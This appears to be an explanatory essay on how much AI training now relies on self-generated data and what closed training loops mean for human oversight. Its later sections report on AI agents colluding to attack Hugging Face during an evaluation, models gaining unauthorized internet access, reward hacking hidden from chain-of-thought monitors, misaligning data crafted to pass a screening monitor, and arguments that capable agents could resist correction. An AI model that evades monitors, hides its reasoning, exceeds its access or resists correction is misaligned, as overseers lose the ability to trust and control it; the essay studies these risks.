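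Counting the human entries in a row doesn't show which side of the line a system is on. AlphaProof has more human entries than Absolute Zero, yet it generated about a thousand proofs for each human proof it started with. The entry "people" can also cover very different amounts of work. The rules of Go fit on a page, while some of AlphaEvolve's evaluators took experts many months. The table also leaves out the learning algorithm, which people designed for the first six systems and, with growing help from AI, for the seventh.

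### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company ran reinforcement learning for this coding model 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, used more computing than pretraining the base model. If most of that computing went into the model's own attempts, as Cursor's description suggests, Composer 1.5 is past the line when measured by computing. But code is unusually easy to test, so the figure may be a poor guide to other fields.

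Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in operations or processor time. To estimate costs, Epoch AI assumes that processors reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where the model writes out its attempts token by token. At the midpoints, 25% and 12.5%, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as much processor time as one in pretraining. If operations were split equally between the two stages, reinforcement learning would therefore take two thirds of the processor time.

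The amount of computing used in each stage of training is also a poor measure of how much the model learns from it. In pretraining, the network receives a correct answer at every token, whereas an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. Training could therefore use most of its computing on the model's own attempts, and the model could still have learned most of what it knows from people.

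Developers turned to reinforcement learning anyway. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that pretraining grew a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4 but only about another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. According to Epoch AI's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the benefit of 100 times more computing when the model answers. Epoch AI adds that the data behind such estimates are thin.

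Another way to measure the shift is to compare models with nearly the same pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post on pretraining loss, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. AECI is a capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

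GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which fits research firm SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with practically no change in pretraining. GPT-4.5 was only 10 points above GPT-4o, despite clearly better pretraining. The index also rose, though by less, across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140 at similar losses.

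This is good evidence that post-training drove much of the progress in those years. It doesn't show that self-generated data did, because post-training also uses demonstrations, tasks and grading rules from people. Dividing 22 by 149 wouldn't give a meaningful percentage, because the index, like Elo ratings, measures differences between models and has no natural zero.

Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. In *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), Cursor reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of reinforcement learning. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and trained it further on a mix with extra code before applying reinforcement learning. Human data and reinforcement learning complemented each other in this case, so it is hard to say how much of the final ability came from each.

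### What developers leave out

Sometimes the total amount of computing is public but how it was divided is not. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification from Anthropic staff that the company's figure of at most 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. The figure therefore limits how much computing reinforcement learning could have used in those models, but doesn't reveal its share. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

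Anthropic has also published a snapshot of how it divides its research computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research took about 12% in one week of July 2026. The 12% reflects who was doing the research, not how much training used self-generated data, since a person can direct a reinforcement learning run and an AI agent can run a pretraining experiment.

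The share of synthetic data is even harder to find. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data of Composer 2.5, a later Cursor model, as undisclosed. Even a published figure would need a definition of "synthetic". If a model rewrites a human textbook as questions and answers, every token is synthetic, but the facts still come from the textbook's author.

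Leading laboratories don't routinely report what they pay experts to write tasks and grading rules, either. Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). This suggests that the work has moved toward reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much laboratories pay for it.

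The missing figure matters because people can supply very few of the examples and still account for most of the cost. Suppose an expert charges $500 to write a task with its grading rules, and a model then makes 512 attempts at 10 cents each. The model has produced 512 of the 513 items, but the expert accounts for about 91% of the spending. If laboratories buy many such tasks, people have moved from writing the answers used in training to writing the questions and setting the standards, and a count of examples would leave out most of that contribution.

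### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human data altogether. The London company was incorporated in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round.

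*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia partners Huang and Lin, describes the company's method. Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a "superlearner", an agent that discovers everything, from basic movement to new science, through the consequences of its own actions. It will learn in simulated worlds, without pretraining or imitating anyone.

As evidence, Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero, writing that removing human games raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But the 3,700-point program also had an older design. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games too, is the closer comparison. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 points, so most of the 1,300-point gain must have come from other improvements.

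Go is also an easy case. In a broad simulated world, a random agent might never earn a reward. Silver's team at DeepMind faced a version of this problem with AlphaStar, which began by imitating recordings of human players and went on to play the video game StarCraft II at grandmaster level. Three of the six cofounders Ineffable named in September had worked on AlphaStar.

Even if the method succeeds, people will still supply a good deal. Someone has to build what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it". Kahn notes that in reinforcement learning "the person training the model establishes" the reward. Ineffable may leave part of the learning algorithm to AI, since Junhyuk Oh, who will run its reinforcement learning, worked in 2025 on using AI to discover such algorithms. People would also have to put contingent facts into the simulation, such as the fact that English speakers call a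 dog a "dog".

By June the company had a deal with Google Cloud to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it still had no product (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*). These reports cover money, staff and hardware but no experimental results, so the evidence for the method still comes from games and small experiments such as self-play pretraining.

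### Sutton's argument about discovery

In June 2026 Richard Sutton argued that ordinary generative AI, trained to imitate examples, can't make real discoveries. His reasoning, as reported in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, is roughly as follows.

1. Discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work.
2. An ordinary generative model produces variations but doesn't evaluate them as it runs.
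3. It therefore can't tell which of its new outputs are good, and has no basis for keeping them.
4. So it can't make discoveries by itself.

Sutton illustrates the third step with an old joke about research that is both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Under this argument, a model might write down a correct new idea by chance, but without a test there would be no way to tell it from the wrong ones.

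The evidence favours Sutton on the second step. One objection is that a language model can evaluate its output to some extent, because it assigns a probability to everything it writes and can criticise a draft when asked. But the probability reflects how closely the text resembles what people write, so a correct but surprising idea may score badly. Self-criticism without outside information also has a poor record.

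Another reply is that few leading systems are still "ordinary" in this sense. Sutton agrees, and calls several existing systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the coding agent Claude Code. According to The Decoder, these systems all have a test outside the generator. A model trained purely on human text could qualify if other software tested its outputs and kept the best, as AlphaEvolve does with a frozen model. Because the argument is about the whole system, how the generator was trained matters less than it first appears.

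AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits poorly on Sutton's list. It was trained mainly by supervised learning on structures that experimenters had measured, and it has no equivalent of winning a game. If AlphaFold counts as a discoverer, then learning from examples can yield new knowledge when the examples are measurements of nature and the pattern extends to new cases. That weakens the first step, or at least means that a laboratory can do the evaluation later.

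Reasoning models also blur the second step. R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning to check its own work, so it now does some of the verifier's checking itself as it writes. Such a model can reject a bad idea without running an outside test, although its checks are less reliable than Lean's.

### What the mathematics of 2026 can settle

In 2026, AI systems that started from human text proved important theorems that nobody had proved before. Constantin attributes to Silver the argument that large language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have written. If "recombine" excludes proofs like these, the claim that the models only recombine is false of these systems. If it includes any proof assembled from known ideas, the claim may be true, but it would also describe a great deal of human mathematics.

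The theorems don't refute Sutton, because developers had also trained these models by reinforcement, and mathematics offers good tests. But they don't show that reinforcement was essential. To find out, a laboratory would have to give two versions of a model the same open problems, computing budget and checker. One version would be stopped after pretraining, and the other trained further on its own attempts. If only the second found proofs, that would show the extra training was useful in practice, but not that the ideas were absent from the first version, which might have found the proofs with many more attempts.

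These results also change little about what people supply. Mathematicians had posed the open problems, and people decided they were worth solving. The systems produced the attempts and, increasingly, the formal proofs, but they did not have to decide which question would open up a new field.

### Leaders who say a threshold has passed

Several heads of AI companies go further and say the "singularity" has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects their statements and defines the term as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk has said much the same since January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, placing us in its "foothills". Anthropic expects that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

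All of them lead organisations that gain from the belief that their technology is about to transform the world. They also see unreleased models and internal data, so their views carry some weight, but outsiders cannot check a remark made on a podcast.

Their threshold concerns whether AI speeds up the development of AI, which can happen without any system crossing the line of departure. An AI that helped a company collect and clean human writing faster would speed up development, but the models would still be learning from people.

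Axios adds that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. These tasks roughly match the right-hand columns of the inventory, where the 2026 systems look much like those of 2017.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between easily verified tasks and open-ended ones. Most tests of AI research ability use easily verified tasks, so in their view good scores are weak evidence of how well AI handles open-ended work.

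*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an experiment called a shadow evaluation. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, turned each paper's main question into an assignment. AI agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer it. The paper reports that the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

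The records of the two runs suggest why. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

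The most revealing failure was that the agents changed too little in response to feedback. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents just added caveats to their papers and carried on in the same direction. A better reviewer alone would not have fixed this, because the agents were already receiving partly reliable criticism.

Two papers are a very small sample. The experts knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to work on, so a fair comparison would need human newcomers with the same deadline. A reader also commented that budgeting and backtracking may depend on the software around the model as much as on the model. The team acknowledges that it is known for a position in this debate, and its members disagree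 about whether the agents lacked creativity or were locked into their first ideas.

These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain the unspent budget or the ignored reviews. Kapoor and colleagues expect fast progress where signals are clear, such as in making existing AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this alone will lead to broad self-improvement. By Amdahl's law, making half of AI research a hundred times faster would not quite double the speed of the whole.

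The boundary can move, however. Research mathematics used to depend on expert readers to check proofs, but with formal proof, software can now check part of it. Rubrics and trained judges are attempts to do something similar for writing, with weaker tests.

### One threshold or many lines

The argument for a single threshold is that a modern model uses the same weights for every field, so practice in one can improve performance in another. Absolute Zero's programming exercises, for example, improved its mathematics. A system that improved AI research might therefore raise performance in every field at once. On this view, the date that matters is when AI research crosses the line, because the other fields will follow.

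But such transfer is uneven, as SPADE's small gains on mathematics competitions showed. AI research also contains both kinds of work, so even that field may not cross the line all at once. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats general intelligence as a continuum and lists recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new technical paradigms and better coordination among agents.

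Judged field by field, the systems in the inventory and the research test look like this.

| Field | Main test | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Rules of the game | Past it, with no human games |
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Past it by number of examples, after a start from human proofs |
| Programming | Running the code | Past it by computing in at least one model, after pretraining on human data |
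| Laboratory science | Measurements | Short of it, since most of the agent's knowledge came from pretraining and papers |
| Open-ended AI research | Expert judgement | Short of it, on the evidence of two attempts |

Developers publish different things, so the table's entries use different measures and can't be ranked precisely. The table still fits the record better than a single date for crossing the line would. A model might learn programming mostly from its own tested attempts while its medical advice still comes from textbooks and raters, and an average of the two wouldn't accurately describe either one.

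For a general model, the most informative measure would be how much ability it loses in each field when developers leave its self-generated data out of training. To measure this, a laboratory would have to train a second large model at great expense and then publish the result.

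## What closed loops mean for human oversight

People who write training data shape a model with every example, and people who rate its answers can mark down behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. A closed loop generates its own exercises and tests its own attempts, so it needs less of this work and people lose some of that influence. Nobody could have read the hundred million proofs that AlphaProof generated, but this hardly matters because Lean checks every step. The lack of human review matters more for an agent that runs commands on real computers, since its result can pass a test even if the steps it took were dangerous.

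People can still inspect or stop a loop at four points.

| Point | What people decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of problems | Which exercises and examples the system may learn from | Harmful material looks harmless, or an exercise has no honest solution |
| Design of the test | What earns a reward | The test rewards something its designers did not want |
| Approval of an update | Whether the changed system replaces the old one | The checks miss a change for the worse |
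| Permission to act | What the system can reach and do | A barrier fails, or nobody put one there |

### Screening what a system learns from

A loop can produce far more training data than people can read, so developers use other models to screen it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested such screening at Anthropic. They had Claude produce fine-tuning data designed to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

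The test was deliberately one-sided, the resulting models were never deployed, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result therefore shows that data can pass a screen and still do harm, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. In most loops, no model is told to write harmful data. But if a proposer were rewarded when its data passed the screen, training would favour whatever passed, including anything the screen wrongly accepted.

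Harmless-looking data can matter because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that developers can partly predict where this will happen before they train. The method represents each prompt by the activity it produces inside the original model, then measures how far a test prompt is from the average of the training data. This distance strongly predicted how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. Training examples written as requests for advice, which resembled the test questions, caused more misalignment than examples with the same meaning written as code to complete. Developers can use the distance to choose which prompts to check, but it isn't enough on its own to identify a dataset as harmful.

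The starting examples deserve particular attention. Yu and colleagues warn that a small bias in them can grow with each round, because a proposer extends the topics and formats it starts from and early rewards reinforce them. Benchmark scores may not show the problem for some time. A person can read 175 starting tasks in an afternoon, and could also read a random sample of the exercises from each later round to check for drift.

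### What a penalty teaches

Developers can build safety into the test by subtracting a penalty from an agent's score whenever a monitor detects that the agent broke a rule. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates when the monitor is imperfect.

In a simple version, finishing a task earns R, and the agent succeeds with probability a if it obeys the rules and b if it breaks them. The monitor catches a share q of violations, and each one it catches costs P. On average, breaking the rules then earns more if

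(b − a)R > qP.

Suppose R is 1, P is 4, a is 0.2 and b is 0.9. The left side is 0.7. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, the right side is 0.8, so obeying the rules has the higher expected value. But if the task can't be done honestly, a is 0 and the left side rises to 0.9, so breaking the rules has the higher expected value under the same monitor.

Training can also lower q. Violations that escape the monitor earn more reward than those it catches, so training makes undetected violations more likely, and more of it could make the agent less safe. A larger penalty helps only while the monitor still catches some violations, and it penalises an honest agent more for each false alarm. Baum argues that this kind of reward encourages an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. Separate alignment training may not solve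 this, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to respect the rules only during that training.

This analysis shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not how often a real model will learn it. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

Google accidentally produced some direct evidence in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks in which the model's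 reasoning gave no sign of the shortcut rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence on whether the model took fewer shortcuts is weaker, because the 26% is an indirect measure from one small run that was not part of any production model. But it gives no reason to think that the penalty reduced them. Written reasoning is one of the few places where people can see how a model reached its answer, and Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there.

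Developers could design better tests if they knew which parts of the reward make a bad trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure these effects during reinforcement learning.

AI agents can also work on safety in a closed loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the model's general ability. Public benchmarks could already measure these failures, so the approach, like any other closed loop, depends on a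 good test.

### Approving an update

Developers who train in batches can test each new version before releasing it. A system that updates itself during use needs an automatic check on each update. For humanoid robots, Nguyen and colleagues propose allowing only updates within an admissible region, a set of changes that depends on the robot's current state. A learned world model predicts how the changed robot would behave, and people set the limits. For example, an update might make a robot carry boxes faster but take longer to stop when someone steps in front of it. The check should reject that update even if the robot's average performance improves.

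In the robotic systems that Nguyen and colleagues surveyed, the job of verifying changes is gradually moving from people to world models. None of the systems explicitly guarantees that an update preserves abilities needed for safety. The researchers therefore recommend tracking how often updates damage those abilities over a robot's whole working life. They also find that robots increasingly adapt through small, reversible modules, which should make a bad change easier to undo.

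Frequent updates need stricter checks. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such fault is 63% after a hundred updates.

### Permission to act

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in an evaluation of agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

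Problems at several inspection points contributed to the incident. Some of the evaluation's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had these tasks. The isolation then failed. The first messages appeared on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, so OpenAI had more than two days in which a good monitor might have caught the problem. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, but this didn't stop the others.

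One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The incident is strong evidence that agents can work together to get around limits in pursuit of a score. It is less clear whether they would do so outside an evaluation, on tasks that can be done honestly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a different kind of failure, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. These cases are weaker evidence that a model would knowingly attack a real system, but they do show that describing an agent's access in writing is no substitute for checking it.

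The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, so people still relied on a model to decide what needed their attention. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

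### A reward that users can adjust

In their essay, Silver and Sutton propose keeping people's wishes inside the loop through a reward that changes in response to the user. They argue that an agent could learn from any of a huge number of grounded signals, such as exam results, energy use or profit, but recognise that users could not steer a system that maximised one fixed signal.

A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with its user and its environment, and output the reward. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If someone wants to learn Spanish, it might use their exam results. In a simplified version with n signals x, the reward is

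r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and learning happens at two levels.

1. *Lower level.* The agent looks for the policy that earns the highest total r, with the weights w held fixed.
2. *Upper level.* The system changes w so that the resulting policy gets better feedback from the user.

Suppose a fitness assistant starts with all the weight on steps. It recommends long walks late in the evening, and the user walks more but sleeps badly and reports being unhappy with the advice. The upper level moves some of the weight to sleep, and the agent learns to suggest morning walks instead. The system has used a handful of ratings from the user and thousands of measurements from the user's watch. Silver and Sutton see this as the scheme's advantage, since a little human data could guide a great deal of autonomous learning.

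They accept that agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they expect some safety benefits. An agent that learns from experience could notice that its behaviour is causing distress and change it. In the well-known thought experiment where an AI turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the AI's reward long before it got that far. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other, and add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

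Silver and Sutton also expect the slowness of physical experiments to limit how fast AI can improve itself. This limit would apply to drug trials, but much less to mathematics or software, where a test may take a second.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement. But Byrnes, who works on aligning such systems, denies that the two-level proposal would make them safe.

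1. Any reward that developers know how to write can be maximised in ways that people would hate.
2. What an agent learns to value can also differ from its reward, especially when it considers a new kind of plan.
3. An agent that learns almost entirely by reinforcement will not care about people unless its reward makes it care, and nobody knows how to write such a reward.
4. Developers currently fix bad behaviour by switching an agent off and changing its training. A capable enough agent would foresee this and plan around it.
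5. User feedback in the two-level scheme only selects among rewards that all have the first problem.
6. The scheme therefore doesn't make a very capable agent reliably steerable.

The first premise is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a gap between its reward and the intended goal. For example, an agent rewarded for the steps counted by a user's wearable tracker could raise the count by having the tracker attached to a paint shaker. There is plenty of evidence that systems exploit such gaps, but it doesn't establish that every possible reward has a dangerous one.

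Byrnes illustrates the second with an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but many people refuse because they do not want to become addicted. Their learned values outweigh the reward they would get. In a machine, a later reward can correct a mistaken value once the agent has acted on it, but the correction comes too late if the action was irreversible.

The third premise is that an agent could understand people very well and still be indifferent to them if it had neither innate social drives nor a habit of imitating people. Watching someone queue for ice cream teaches an observer that queuing leads to ice cream, but it gives the observer a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. Byrnes argues that most people also have innate social drives, such as empathy and a wish to fit in, and that language models pick up similar behaviour by imitating human text.

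The argument applies only in part to the systems of 2026, because the leading models still start from human text. It applies more directly to Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to do without pretraining. The company also has funding from the British government's investment unit, Sovereign AI (2026).

The fourth premise is the main point of disagreement with Silver and Sutton. They expect people to correct a bad reward by trial and error, which works as long as the agent permits the correction. Byrnes thinks trial and error will keep working, and keep producing impressive and profitable systems, until agents become capable enough to resist correction. Nobody knows how capable that is, or whether there would be a clear warning first.

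On the fifth, Byrnes imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights and calls the range of choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He needs more argument for this step, because combining signals can remove a fault that each has on its own, as adding sleep did for the fitness assistant. But no combination helps if the agent can control the measurements. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the user's feedback could be seen as the agent's overall reward, with the other signals only as means to it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then gain by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving better feedback.

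Byrnes considers rewarding an agent only for results within the next hour, which would reduce its motive for dangerous long-term schemes but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes doubts that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems will help much with this kind of agent, and stresses that developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. Rubric-based judges partly address this last problem because they score work against written instructions, though they still make mistakes. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists but nobody has found it yet.

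### Replies to Byrnes

Silver is more cautious than the objection might suggest. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he favoured "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals at a 2025 conference. This view concerns how society should treat AI, and doesn't explain how to write a reward that would make an agent want to cooperate when it could gain more by not cooperating.

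In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems, and that doing so would give them useful tools for alignment. Byrnes expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future without any new ideas". Another commenter predicted that such patches would work in every case people tested, until eventually they failed. The events of July 2026 fit that prediction better than Byrnes's, although some models now cheat very rarely in tests.

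Another reader asked whether reinforcement might give the agent a collection of habits and aversions rather than an explicit aim of getting reward. Many human values seem to work that way. Byrnes answered that the argument doesn't depend on the agent having such an aim, because an agent could be callous out of habit as well as by calculation.

The July incident supports the first premise even for models that learned from human text. It supports the fourth less strongly. The agents tried to interfere with how OpenAI scored them, but the investigators attribute this to the evaluation itself, not to a lasting plan to resist correction.

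### Waiting periods and outside assessors

Some companies have added checkpoints to the loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait gives people time to examine a new model before it helps build its successor.

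The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the training delay will change much. In its December 2026 response to Amodei's post, its modelling found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This may be partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate doesn't cover the 14-day wait, but that probably also has little effect on the pace of research, since researchers can keep using the previous model then too.

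A 14-day waiting period could still be worthwhile if people can examine enough in that time to find a serious fault. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. The investigation would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Two weeks would be enough for narrower tests.

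Outside assessors now also work inside some laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the staff's reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that allow it to redact confidential information and request publication delays.

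An earlier review had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block the review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they could assess the company's reasoning only on the evidence it had chosen to include.

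Even with access, human investigators can have too much material to review themselves. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators reported that, apart from what they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

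The investigators also depended on OpenAI's willingness to let them in. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A LessWrong commenter proposed removing that pressure with a law requiring companies to admit investigators after a sufficiently serious incident and give them the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.
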